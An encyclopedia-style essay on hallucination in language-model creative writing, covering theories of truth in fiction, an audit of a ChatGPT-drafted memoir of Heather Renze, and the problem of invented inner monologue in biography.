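# Hallucination in creative writing by language models

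## What counts as hallucination when the task is to invent

A large language model produces text by predicting, from the preceding words, which words are likely to come next. Hallucination usually means output that conflicts with, or has no support in, whatever the text ought to match, such as real-world facts or a document that a user has asked the model to summarise. Most research on hallucination concerns factual work, where an invented court ruling or drug dose can do harm. But people also ask these models for memoirs, dramatised science, conversations with fictional characters and novels. In that kind of writing, an invention may be what the user wanted or a mistake, and the wording alone often doesn't show which.

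Inner monologue, the thoughts or feelings a text attributes to someone from the inside, is a good test case. Novelists invent it constantly, but a biographer who invents it without a letter or interview as evidence has made something up about a real person. The difference is the reference, meaning what a reader could check the sentence against.

### Where the detail comes from

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns each token $x_t$ in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A page of a story takes several hundred draws.

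Suppose a woman asks a model for a chapter about her grandmother and says only that her grandmother started work in a cotton mill in 1931. After the model writes "On her first morning", the likely continuations include the noise of the looms and an older worker who shows the new girl how to tie back her hair, because accounts of mills and of first days at work have shaped the model's probabilities. The older worker sounds right because many real accounts contain someone like her, but the user never mentioned her. The model samples her in the same way as the year 1931, which the user did supply, and nothing in the finished text distinguishes the two. The likely word and the true word tend to coincide when the prompt contains a fact or the training text repeated it often, but the model still computes probabilities and samples a word when the fact is missing.

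Alansari and Luqman (2025) write in *Large Language Models Hallucination* that these models favour coherence and fluency over factual correctness because they are probabilistic. They add that errors were easier to spot in older, simpler language models, which often produced obvious nonsense. Developers can change the probabilities by further training or by putting sources into the prompt, but the model still samples its output from likely continuations.

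### Categories made for summaries and answers

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the technical term "hallucination" to computer vision, where researchers used it for helpful kinds of invention, such as adding detail to a low-resolution image or filling a hole in a picture. Researchers on text generation then adopted the word for a fault. The definition that Ji and colleagues regard as standard is generated content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

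"Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" divides hallucinations into two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. For example, an article gives 2019 as the year the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as a summary's claim that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the source does not mention China. The added claim is unverified but may well be true, and according to the survey such additions sometimes supply correct and helpful background.

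In one of Ji and colleagues' translation examples, the Chinese original means that Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday, but the output says that he went happily with his friend. They class this as extrinsic hallucination. The word "happily" adds a small detail about Michael's feelings, which is plainly a fault in a translation, but no reader would question it in a short story based on the same sentence.

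A second distinction is between faithfulness, which is consistency with the source the model received, and factuality, which is agreement with the world. A faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake and so is not factual. Alansari and Luqman divide factuality errors into contradiction, such as naming Dammam as the capital of Saudi Arabia, and fabrication, such as claiming that someone named Sarah Collins travelled to Mars. They count output as unfaithful if it ignores the user's instruction, alters the supplied context or contradicts its own reasoning.

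All of these categories come from tasks where a lack of support is nearly enough to count a statement as an error. Everything in a summary should come from the article, and the answer to a question about a capital city can be checked against outside sources. Even among such tasks, Ji and colleagues observe that tolerance for hallucination varies. It is very low in summarisation and in turning tables of data into prose, and higher in open-ended conversation, where designers also want to engage the user. Fiction requires much more tolerance still. A checker that only compared a novel with its one-line prompt would flag nearly every sentence as an extrinsic hallucination.

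Alansari and Luqman acknowledge a "gray zone" in creative writing and try to define it by intention. They say creativity is deliberate and goal-driven, while neither the designer nor the user typically intends a hallucination. But intention doesn't separate the two well. The woman with the grandmother may have wanted vivid scenes, but the older mill worker still isn't real. A novelist may be delighted by a plot turn he never asked for, and that doesn't make it a hallucination. It is more useful to ask what the sentence has to match than who wanted it.

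### Four references

*A Survey on Large Language Model Hallucination via a Creativity Perspective* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) reports a scheme that sorts hallucinations by what they conflict with: the user's input, the text generated so far, or established fact. This scheme nearly suits creative writing, but it has no obvious category for hallucinations about the contents of other people's fiction.

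A creative text can have four kinds of reference. The real world is the reference for a memoir and for the street plan in a realistic novel set in Glasgow. A source document is the reference when someone asks for a dramatisation of a trial transcript or a research paper. An existing fictional work is the reference for sequels, fan fiction and role-play. The fourth kind is the story's own earlier statements, which constrain whatever follows. For example, a character who loses an arm in chapter three cannot have both arms in chapter nine. Editors call this kind of slip a continuity error.

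An existing fictional work is an unusual case because the statements in it were never true in the ordinary sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "Sherlock Holmes was a brilliant detective", which seems at best true in a work of fiction, from "Many readers pity Anna Karenina", which seems true outright. A model that has Holmes living in Leeds still makes a mistake, though not about any real person.

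A story can be checked against more than one reference, and the results can conflict. In one of Conan Doyle's stories, Holmes concludes that a snake reached its victim by a rope. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) relays the objection that the snake is a Russell's viper, which is not a constrictor and could not have climbed the rope. Holmes's solution fails when checked against the real world. Whether it also fails inside the story depends on how much of the real world the story contains, a question philosophers have worked on for decades.

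### What makes a statement true in a story

The best-known account of what is true in a story comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in *Truth in Fiction* (1978). Lewis considers every possible world, meaning every complete way things could have gone, in which somebody tells the same story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if it holds in the worlds among these that differ least from the actual one. Lewis also gives a variant that compares them with the world as the story's original community believed it to be, instead of with the actual world.

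The definition explains how a story can contain far more than its sentences state. Doyle never mentions that Holmes has two nostrils, but in the nearest worlds where Watson's reports are fact, Holmes is an ordinary human being and has two. Inspector Lestrade's blood type is O in some of the nearest worlds and not in others, so the stories leave it open. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* sets out the other two versions along with a stricter one that counts only what holds in every world where someone tells the story as fact, however strange that world is. Lewis thought the stricter version suited readers who refuse to read in anything that is not explicit. A checking program that worked this way would treat Holmes's second nostril as unsupported.

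Whether the viper could climb the rope depends on which version we use. Under the shared-belief version, it could if Doyle's first readers generally believed that such snakes could climb ropes. It could not if the actual world sets the standard. Lewis also suggested a way to save the story, in a remark quoted by Futility Closet. The text never quite states that Holmes was right, so perhaps he was wrong.

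A statement added to an existing story can be true in that story, false in it, or about something the story leaves open. A new Sherlock Holmes story that gives him one nostril conflicts with the originals, even though it contradicts none of their sentences. One that gives Lestrade type O blood fills a gap. García-Carpintero discusses a proposal by Williams and Woodward that some gaps let the reader imagine either answer, while others rule out imagining any answer. Whether the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* sees real ghosts seems to be a gap of the first kind. A sequel that settled the question would damage Henry James's story without contradicting any sentence in it.

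Sometimes the reference contradicts itself. Watson has one war wound, which Doyle puts in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. In his *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis proposes to divide an inconsistent fiction into consistent fragments and to count as true whatever is true in some fragment. Under this proposal, it is true in the stories that the wound is in the shoulder and true that it is in the leg, but not true that Watson was wounded in both places. A model that continues the series can therefore agree with Doyle by putting the wound in either place, but not in both.

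Lewis's account also explains why a novel and a memoir can share every word. He sees storytelling as pretence. Doyle pretended to be a doctor named Watson who was publishing truthful memoirs, while a real memoirist who writes the same "I saw" means it. García-Carpintero argues that pretence alone is not a sufficient explanation. His counterexample is a half-page story by Julio Cortázar in which a man reads a novel whose events turn out to be happening around him and lead to his own murder. No narrator could plausibly report this as known fact. Readers work it out because they take the text as something Cortázar offers them to imagine, so what is true in the story depends on what its author is doing in telling it.

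Open for Debate's *Truth, fiction and LLMs* (2024), a post on a Cardiff University philosophy blog, argues that a novel written entirely by a model has no reflective observer behind it, only a very complex calculation about the next word. If so, the decision to offer the text as fiction or as fact has to come from the user who requests it and whoever puts "a novel" or "a memoir" on the cover.

### One sentence in four settings

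A model might invent the sentence "She knew at once that she had been wrong, and she dreaded telling anyone."

In a new novel about a woman who exists nowhere else, the sentence has nothing outside the book to match. If the narrator is reliable, writing the sentence makes it true in the story. It can still be an error if it contradicts something the story said earlier, for example that she learned of her mistake gradually, over a whole winter, or that she had already told her sister about it with some relief.

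If the same words appear in a memoir, the reference is a real life. Nothing supports the sentence when the model generates it, so it is a hallucination by the definition above, though nobody can yet call it false. The woman can settle the matter if she reads the draft. She may remember the dread, in which case the model made a lucky guess and she can keep the sentence, or she may remember being relieved, in which case it is false. If she has died and left no record of how she felt, nobody can ever verify it. An honest editor would then cut it or mark it as a guess, because a memoir presents its sentences as things that somebody remembers.

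In an adaptation of a scientific paper, each part of the sentence has to be judged separately. If the paper reports that new measurements contradicted the research group's earlier hypothesis, it supports "had been wrong" but not the dread, which is an extrinsic hallucination against the paper. If the methods section describes two years of repeat measurements before the group gave up the hypothesis, "at once" contradicts the source and is an intrinsic hallucination. The scientist is also a real person, so the dread must be judged against the real world too, as in the memoir. A writer can remove that problem by replacing her with a character readers know is invented, but the findings would still have to match the paper.

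In the last case, the model role-plays Emma Woodhouse, the heroine of Jane Austen's *Emma*, and the reference is the novel. Austen's Emma discovers that Mr Elton has been courting her and not her friend Harriet, and she dreads telling Harriet. The sentence therefore fits the book well in a scene set just after that discovery, even though Austen never wrote it, but it is an error in a scene set the week before, when Emma is still sure of herself. A user who asks for Emma on a space station has deliberately dropped parts of the reference, and the model can then make errors only about the parts the user keeps, presumably her confidence and her matchmaking.

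### The quarrel over the word, and over its value

Some researchers think "hallucination" is the wrong term. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, prefer the psychiatric word for a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive. Among the reasons they collect is that a hallucination is a perception, so the word suggests that a model has sensory experience. "Confabulation" is also more neutral towards people with mental illness, and it covers what healthy people routinely do when they fill gaps in a memory with plausible detail. That last reason fits the grandmother's chapter well. But Sui and colleagues admit that papers on language models commonly use the two words interchangeably, so a change of term would not by itself sort harmless inventions from harmful ones.

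Their larger claim is that confabulated text has narrative value, and they tested part of that claim. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or non-stories, and used its output, from 0 to 1, as a "narrativity" score. They then scored replies from three dialogue datasets in which earlier researchers had separated hallucinated replies from truthful ones.

| Collection | Origin of the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
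|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies score higher on narrativity in all three collections, but this is limited support for the thesis. People wrote the original replies in FaithDial, so the gap there measures human embellishment. In HaluEval, the only collection whose hallucinations all come from a chatbot, the gap nearly disappears. Sui and colleagues also found that replies with higher narrativity were more coherent. The association is statistically significant across some 65,000 replies, but the statistical model's pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much of the variation it accounts for, is only 0.004. None of the texts are stories, and Sui and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether human readers benefit.

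*Critical Confabulation* (Sui, 2026), a follow-up, makes a narrower case. It masks one event in a timeline of a character's life, taken from unpublished texts, and asks models to supply it. The stated aim is controlled speculation that does not sacrifice historical accuracy. This is close to what a good historical novelist does with a gap in the archive, and it depends on somebody keeping track of which event was guessed.

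Other authors defend hallucination as a source of new ideas. Jiang and colleagues compare it with heliocentrism, which scholars once dismissed as a factual error, and with Fleming's accidental discovery of penicillin. These analogies offer limited support, because astronomers accepted heliocentrism after checking it against observations, and penicillin became a medicine after years of laboratory work. Jiang and colleagues allow for such testing by describing creativity as a phase that generates candidates followed by one that assesses and refines them. They also concede that research on the link between hallucination and creativity is still limited. Yang (2025), in *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, likewise presents some "intelligent" hallucinations as a catalyst for creativity, with a focus on scientific discovery. Definitions of creativity in this research can differ greatly from literary ones.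 *Shakespearean Sparks* (2025), which compares creativity and hallucination layer by layer inside models, measures creativity as the diversity of correct answers across repeated samples, which suits questions with several right answers but not short stories.

The most careful study of the middle ground concerns outputs that nobody can currently check. In *Beyond Noise*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to create new scientific concepts in three technical domains. They rated the results for novelty and verifiability, and separated what they call creative synthesis from groundless fabrication. Across 32,400 generations and 1,080 human judgments, creative synthesis made up 4.7%, a share that persisted when they changed the model, domain or generation method. In a further test, models could approximate some scientific concepts that first appeared after their training data ended.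 Unverifiable outputs can therefore have value, at least in science, although creative synthesis was rare.

This may carry over only partly to creative writing about real people. A new scientific concept is unverifiable because nobody has tested it yet, and a later experiment may vindicate it. But nobody can ever check what a dead woman privately thought in 1931, because she was the only witness. Novelty counts in favour of the concept but not of a guess about her thought, since an original guess is no more likely to be right than a dull one.

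All of these defences concern what an invention is worth to the writer, or to a field that can test it, but they leave open whether a reader will come to believe something false. Even Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025), who favour invention, want safeguards against this. In *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, they trained a small model on 5,000 examples of surreal and metaphorical prose so that it would hallucinate more, and tried it on ten users, one of whom compared it to being nudged "off-script in the best way". They insist that users must consent and that designers must label the output, and they suggest that products could offer separate imaginative and factual modes so that nobody mistakes one for the other. They compare this to stage magic, where the audience has agreed to be fooled.

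Lewis had the same worry about ordinary fiction. In the postscripts he describes an understanding between author and readers that certain things in a novel will match the truth, and he warns that readers who rely on it can pick up errors if the author is mistaken or means to deceive them. Someone who publishes a model's inventions without noticing them is mistaken in this sense. The older worker who ties back the girl's hair is a good detail if the granddaughter prints her chapter as a short story, but if she prints it as family history, her cousins will remember a kind woman at the mill who may never have existed.

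## Invented scenes in accounts of real lives

Most families could not check a chapter like the granddaughter's, because ordinary lives leave too few written records. But Heather Renze, an early employee of the software company Evernote, had written two memoirs and kept transcripts of her talks. ChatGPT had also drafted a book of anecdotes about her life. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) reports the results of having those anecdotes checked against the record.

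The book has 366 entries, one for each day of a leap year. They average about 543 words, and each tells a first-person anecdote with a lesson. Several OpenAI models wrote the entries, mostly in July and August 2025. The audit took place on 13 July 2026, before Renze assembled a shorter gift edition. She knows of no earlier audit of this kind, though she says her literature search was unsystematic. The paper is an August 2026 preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

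### The audit and its four verdicts

Renze built the record from both memoirs, notes on her anecdotes, 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, a list of her speaking engagements, and a music catalogue with dated notes about her life. She left out the book and the ChatGPT conversations behind it because neither could independently confirm the book's scenes. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models identified the central scene of each entry, meaning one specific episode with a place, people and an event. They searched the record for that scene and assigned one of four verdicts, with a note of the evidence. Renze answered four questions that only she could answer, such as whether a car accident happened when she was 13 or when she was an adult.

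| Verdict | Definition | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The record corroborates the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | The setting or person is real, but the specific scene is invented | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the record anchors the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The scene asserts something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

Renze's main figure, the verification-failure rate, counts every entry that is not verified:

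$$\frac{227 + 108 + 19}{366} = \frac{354}{366} = 96.7\%$$

She gives a 95% confidence interval of 94.4% to 98.1%. Because the agents checked every entry, the interval reflects how the rate might vary if the same process produced more entries, not uncertainty about this book. It also treats the entries as independent, which is doubtful because some falsehoods recur.

An entry that fails verification may still be true, because the scene may have happened without being recorded. Renze therefore calls only the 19 contradicted entries "fabricated". Her rubric is looser and describes both weak and unverified scenes as inventions, although a search that finds nothing cannot show that a scene was invented. The record is also slanted. More than 80% of the checking relies on the memoirs and the notes on anecdotes, so "verified" mostly means that Renze has told the story before.

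How much an unverified claim should worry a reader depends on how much evidence the search could reach. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles without consulting any source, then used another model to check a sample of the claims. On randomly chosen subjects, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2%, and left 30.5% unverified. The unverified share rose from 4% for subjects closely linked to the starting topic to 43% for more remote ones, but the refuted share never rose above 2%.

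One of Saeed and Razniewski's articles describes the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a research society. They checked ten claims from the article against Wikipedia, which supported four and neither supported nor contradicted the other six. When they searched a wider set of websites, they found support for five of those six.

There are few other sources to check for a private evening in Renze's past, so most of her unverified entries will stay unverified. The encyclopedia figures are no reason to think these entries are true, because a model may have learned an obscure fact about a conference from its training text but had no comparable way to learn what happened that evening. Renze argues that the 19 contradictions show the unverified entries cannot be presumed "probably fine". Her warning is fair, but the contradictions don't show how often the unverified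 scenes are false.

### What survived and what recurred

Nearly all of the 12 verified entries are facts from Renze's public career or stories she has told for years. She joined Evernote as employee number eight, and nobody celebrated when the company reached 100 million users. A college interviewer at Kodak asked her how many gas stations there were in the United States. She lived on a sailboat in Mexico and in an RV at Disney World.

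Renze found nine premises that seemed to recur in the false entries. The models wrote that she had children, although she has none. They also wrote that she was an ocean-going sailor, that a car hit her in adulthood, and that she had chemotherapy, which was not part of her cancer treatment. In an entry for 15 April, she gives her first keynote speech on the ice in Antarctica and worries that the microphone might freeze.

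Renze measured the recurrence with keyword searches of the agents' notes, which found matches on 31 different days. The searches counted all mentions, and some of the mentions were accurate. The search for the car accident in adulthood also matched the entry for 30 May, which the agents had verified because it describes a real accident from her teens. The search for ocean sailing matched another verified entry, about moving from a house to a sailboat. Renze also ruled that one of the nine premises, about her education, was true.

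The list of 19 contradicted entries is better evidence. The adult accident appears only in April, the children only in August and the ocean voyages only in December, while the Antarctic speech or conference appears between February and October. Renze compares the recurring falsehoods to attractors, states to which a process keeps returning. The clustered ones may have a simpler explanation. If a model wrote the entries in one long chat, mentioning "the kids" in one entry would make children more likely in the next. But Renze has no record of the order in which the models wrote the entries, so this is only a guess.

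### Grounded drift

The entry for 1 May has Renze at Evernote, owing work to three stakeholders and crying at two in the morning. She did work at Evernote, and the agents neither verified nor contradicted the scene. She may well have cried over a deadline there, but a tearful late night is as predictable in a story about a young technology company as the kindly older worker is in one about a cotton mill.

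Renze uses the term "grounded drift" for the pattern in which an invented scene contains real people, employers or places. The real details make the text hard to check casually. A friend who remembers that Renze worked at Evernote may trust the rest of a scene because the employer is correct. He would probably be suspicious of a scene set at a company where she never worked.

Several of the contradicted entries change a real fact into something similar but false. Renze's sailboat in Mexico becomes a boat she is about to sail to New Zealand. Her stay in a recreational vehicle at Disney World becomes a trip there with children she doesn't have. Her teenage accident becomes one in adulthood that leaves her in a hospital bed, unsure whether she will walk again. In each case the model started from something close to the truth, whether or not by chance, and continued it in a likely direction.

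The pattern can do serious harm outside memoir. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and had tried to kill a third. Euronews (2025) reported that the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reported that it also included a scene of two dead boys, aged seven and ten, at a pond near the family home in Trondheim in December 2020. The privacy group noyb took up his case and announced a complaint against OpenAI in *AI hallucinations* (2025). Holmen feared that readers would assume the story had some basis in fact, and the correct details about his family made that more likely.

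### Re-rating the entries

Models assigned almost all of the verdicts, so Renze was using one model's judgement to measure other models' inventions. To test the verdicts, she had two more raters from a different model family judge 60 entries each. Rater B had seen a little of the original audit, and Rater C none of it.

Rater B agreed with the original audit about whether a scene was verified on 57 of 60 entries (95.0%), and rater C agreed on 59 of 60 (98.3%). These figures mean little because the original audit had verified only three of the entries in rater B's sample and one in rater C's. A rater who marked every entry unverified without reading it would have had the same agreement rates.

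The original audit had failed 116 entries across the two samples, and the new raters verified only one of them. So there is no sign that the audit overlooked many corroborated scenes. But the new raters confirmed only one of the four scenes that the audit had verified. The number of verified scenes is evidently very small, but it is uncertain which scenes should count as verified.

For all four verdicts, Renze reports Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

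$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of entries on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater had assigned the same number of each verdict at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Rater B gave the original verdict on 38 of 60 entries, so $p_o$ is 0.633. Both sets of ratings consist mainly of weak and unverified verdicts, so $p_e$ is about 0.402. Kappa is therefore 0.387, which is usually described as fair agreement. Rater C gave the original verdict on 49 entries, for a kappa of 0.573, or moderate agreement.

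Renze gives no kappa for the simpler question of verified or not, because the statistic is unreliable when nearly every answer is the same. The formula gives 0.375 for rater B and zero for rater C, who verified nothing. These low values confirm that the high percentages are weak evidence of reliability, though they don't show that the raters were careless.

Most of the disagreement is over whether to rate an entry weak or unverified. The entry for 22 January contains the claim "At Evernote, I was working 80-hour weeks." The record documents the job thoroughly but doesn't mention those hours. The nearest match is a training event that lasted "four hundred and eighty hours". The original audit rated the entry unverified because nothing supported the claim, while both new raters chose weak because the employer was real. The rubric allows either rating because it doesn't define what counts as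 a setting.

Thirteen of rater B's 22 disagreements are over whether an entry is unverified or weak. Rater C changed nine entries from unverified to weak and none the other way. For future audits, Renze proposes a tie-break under which an entry counts as weak only if a specific, named and datable thing from the record appears inside the scene. An employer mentioned as backdrop would not be enough. She wrote the rule after seeing the disagreements and did not apply it to her own figures. Auditors would still have to decide what is backdrop, and the 1 May entry could be classified either way.

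The 5.2% figure for contradicted entries, the only verdict that means false, should be read as one rater's estimate. Renze considers this figure safer, but in that sample the original audit had found two contradicted entries and rater B found six, with only one entry in common.

These judgements are also hard for anyone else to check. Renze published the date and verdict of every entry but withheld the entries and most of the evidence, to avoid spreading false claims about a named person. Outsiders can therefore repeat her arithmetic but can't compare the entries with her life. She could resolve much of the doubt by rating a sample herself without seeing the earlier verdicts, which she leaves for future work.

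Renze discloses that a language model also drafted the paper under her direction, and that an earlier version of this disclosure wrongly described the verdicts as human work. The paper still contains errors. It gives rater C's failure rate as 59 out of 60, although rater C verified nothing and so failed all 60. It also says that nobody kept the prompts that might explain the failures, but publishes the prompt elsewhere. None of this overturns the main result, but the finer percentages deserve caution.

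### Writing with and without the record

The material the models were given explains much of the 96.7%. Their documented instructions consisted of a template, two sample entries containing personal facts, and a quotation for the day. They did not receive the memoirs or the talks. The template called for an anecdote, and a model that has none can only invent one or decline. A human ghostwriter who had to supply a stranger's memories from a list of quotations would also get nearly all of them wrong.

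The models probably received some further facts, because it is hard to see how a model could guess the Kodak interviewer's question about gas stations. One of the ChatGPT conversations was titled "Bio-based Anecdote Generation", and Renze acknowledges that the chats or the models' training data may have contained more about her than the documented inputs.

Two of the drafting models, o3 and o4-mini, were also unreliable about people in general. OpenAI (2025) published their results on PersonQA, a test of publicly available facts about people, in April of that year, a few months before the models helped write the book. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong.

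In August 2026 Renze repeated the experiment on 60 of the days with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both received the archived instructions and the day's quotation. In a third condition, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from her record, a technique known as grounding. To select the excerpts, a program took up to six longer words from the quotation, found the lines of the record that contained most of them, and added six short passages to the prompt. The prompt included instructions to use only corroborated material, not to invent employers, events, people or dates, and to say when the model did not know.

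Renze threw out one round of ratings because the agent that produced them had also generated these entries. New raters then judged the entries and the 2025 originals without knowing which model had written each one.

| Entries for the same 60 days | Verified | Weak | Unverified | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 originals, rated again | 1 | 16 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 without the record | 0 | 1 | 59 | 0 |
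| Claude Sonnet 5 without the record | 0 | 14 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 with excerpts | 10 | 26 | 24 | 0 |

Neither newer model produced any verified scenes without the record, which is unsurprising because even a better model cannot reliably describe events it has no information about.

When GPT-5.4 had excerpts of true material and an instruction to stay within them, verified scenes rose from none to 10 (p = 0.0013), but 50 of the 60 entries (83.3%) still failed. Grounded drift also increased. Weak entries, in which the model surrounded real names and places from the excerpts with details that the raters could not find in the record, rose from 1 to 26.

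The 83.3% may overstate how often the model disobeyed, because the raters were told to mark any entry with nothing checkable in it as unverified, even if the model had correctly said that it had no suitable memory. For example, a quotation about patience brings up lines that contain the word "patience", but these might not include a story worth telling. The published counts do not separate such refusals from inventions. The 26 weak entries are harder to excuse, since each contains a specific detail that the raters judged unsupported.

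The raters also saw little of the record. For each entry they received a few passages found by the same keyword method, which used only the first six eligible words of a text, so they could easily have missed evidence for a true scene. They found no contradictions in any of the 240 entries, whereas the original audit had found them in about one entry in twenty, so they probably missed evidence against scenes too.

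These ratings raise a problem for Renze's account of grounded drift, which she had said in advance would fail if unverified entries outnumbered weak ones. In the original audit, weak entries outnumbered unverified ones 227 to 108, and they made up 43% of rater B's verdicts and 82% of rater C's. But in the last rating of the 2025 entries, unverified entries outnumbered weak ones 43 to 16. Renze labels this last rating as the original audit in her results and does not discuss the conflict. The limited excerpts may explain it, since a rater who cannot see that Renze worked at Evernote will find no anchor in a scene set there. Grounded drift clearly happens, but it may not be the most common failure.

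### Other checks on generated lives

Renze's audit covers one book and one woman, whose life is unusually well documented. Most related work measures other things, so it doesn't show whether the audit's results apply more widely. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), for example, estimates how often biographies of 524 computer scientists, written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, are consistent with a set of facts collected about each person. This method can catch a wrong university or prize, but it would miss an invented evening in the laboratory unless the scene conflicted with one of the collected facts.

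Research on digital twins, models set up to imitate a specific person, has mostly tested attitudes and manner. *TwinVoice* (2025), for example, tests whether a model can choose or write the reply that a given individual would make. A twin could do this well and still describe a childhood that the person never had. In oral history, *Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (2025) covers text classification and sentiment analysis of testimony that people have already given.

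Sui's study of masked events comes closer, because it tests how well a model can guess a missing part of a real life from the rest. It uses timelines of 156 little-known people in an archive of Black writing and thought. A GPT-5 model did best, correctly guessing 59.7% of hidden events, while most models stayed below 50%. Models did best on events about a person's roles, at 44.8% on average, and worst on opinions and inner states, at 24.9%, perhaps because the surrounding events reveal so little about what a person thought.

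Even these scores overstate the models' accuracy, because a guess counts as correct if a program finds its storyline similar enough to the real event. One timeline in the study is about Tyrone Guyton, a 14-year-old whom police shot dead in California in 1973. In its entry for 1974, the policemen have still not been indicted, and the community is outraged. One model guessed that the Black Panther Party had held a rally in Oakland to demand justice, and this counted as correct. Such a rally fits the period and the place and may have happened, but a historian who printed it based on that score would be committing grounded drift.

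### What to do with an unsupported scene

Renze proposes that the subject's own written rulings should override every other verdict. The subject's ruling on her education shows why, since it cleared claims that the agents had flagged as false. She is also the only person who could settle many of the unverified entries, but she recorded just four rulings for the whole book. Such rulings require a living subject with time to read the draft, and they are only as accurate as her memory. Renze cites a laboratory study in which chatbots strengthened false memories in people who had witnessed an event. A subject who reads a vivid, plausible invented scene about her past may likewise come to remember it as real, so it would be safer to ask her what happened before showing her the draft.

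Her other remedy is to keep the reflection and drop the scene. The entry for 3 December describes everyone giving Renze advice as she prepares to sail to New Zealand. An editor could delete the voyage and keep a general thought about unwanted advice. If the record contains a true anecdote on the same theme, the editor could use that instead. Renze plans to search her writing for more such anecdotes. She has not yet measured how readers respond to the rewritten entries.

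The editor also has to check the reflection for claims about Renze's life. "I learned that the hard way" is such a claim and would need evidence like any other memory, unlike a general remark such as "Advice often tells you more about the adviser."

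## Invented inner monologue and misplaced character knowledge

An editor who doubts a scene in a memoir can look for a calendar entry, an email or a colleague who was there. A thought is harder to check because the only direct evidence of it is what the thinker said or wrote, and people record very few of their thoughts.

Suppose a model drafts a biography of a real company founder and writes, "The night before the launch she lay awake, thinking of her father's failed shop." That sentence makes four claims, and each needs different evidence.

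| Claim | What could confirm it | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company launched its product the next day | Press coverage, company records | Records that give another date |
| She lay awake that night | A message she sent at 3 a.m., her partner's memory, her own account | Evidence that she worked at the office until morning |
| She thought of the shop | A diary entry or letter from the time, or a later interview | Her own denial, or proof that the shop had not yet failed |
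| Her father had a shop and it failed | A business register, a bankruptcy notice, relatives | Records that he sold it at a profit or never owned one |

An editor can't verify the thought from a correct launch date, but the date may make the whole sentence look researched, as a real employer does in grounded drift.

The claim that her father's shop failed is the easiest to overlook because the sentence takes it for granted. Linguists call such a claim a presupposition, and it remains implied even when the rest of the sentence is denied. "She was not thinking of her father's failed shop" still implies that the shop failed. If the founder reads the draft and says she was thinking about the servers that night, the editor may cut the thought but leave a mention of the failed shop in another chapter.

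Documents can sometimes disprove a thought attributed to someone, even though they could never confirm it. If the shop closed two years after the launch, she cannot have lain awake over its failure at the time. If it closed when she was nine, she could have had the thought, but a bankruptcy notice can't show that she did. The false premises Renze lists in her generated memoir include a fear of a diagnosis that in fact went unnoticed.

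The founder's own account is the best evidence available. A diary entry from that night is more reliable than an interview twenty years later, because by then she may have told the story of the shop so often that she connects it with the wrong night.

A biographer with no source for the thought might still argue that it is likely, since many children of bankrupt shopkeepers would think of the shop on such a night. That would justify writing "she may have thought of it". But a model produces the thought because it is typical of stories about founders, so its appearance in the draft is no extra evidence that this founder had it.

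### Other people's minds in fiction and non-fiction

A novelist can say what an invented character is thinking without any evidence. This freedom is central to the German literary theorist Käte Hamburger's account of fiction. In *The Logic of Literature*, published in German in 1957, she argues that only third-person fiction can present another person's consciousness from within. We have to infer real people's thoughts from what they say and do, but a novelist can just write "she feared" or "she hoped". Hamburger treats the free use of such verbs about a third person as a sign of fiction.

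She puts first-person novels in a separate category because their narrators report their own minds, as real memoirists do. This distinction matters for generated memoirs. A reader of a biography may wonder how the writer knows that "she lay awake, thinking of her father's failed shop." The same sentence in the first person doesn't raise that question in a memoir, because the apparent author would know.

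In *Transparent Minds* (1978), Dorrit Cohn, a literary scholar who built on Hamburger's work, described three ways of presenting thought in third-person fiction. A narrator can describe the thought ("She dreaded the morning"), quote it ("I'll end up like Dad, she thought") or blend it into the narration ("Tomorrow she would end up like Dad"), which Cohn calls narrated monologue. Narrated monologue needs no verb of thinking, so an editor searching a draft for "thought" and "felt" would miss it.

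In *The Distinction of Fiction* (1999), Cohn points out that historians who keep to their evidence mark guesses about what people thought or felt with phrases such as "must have". Lytton Strachey's biography *Queen Victoria* (1921) ends with the dying queen's memories going back to her childhood, and Strachey introduces them with "perhaps". Without that word, he would be claiming to know what nobody could have told him.

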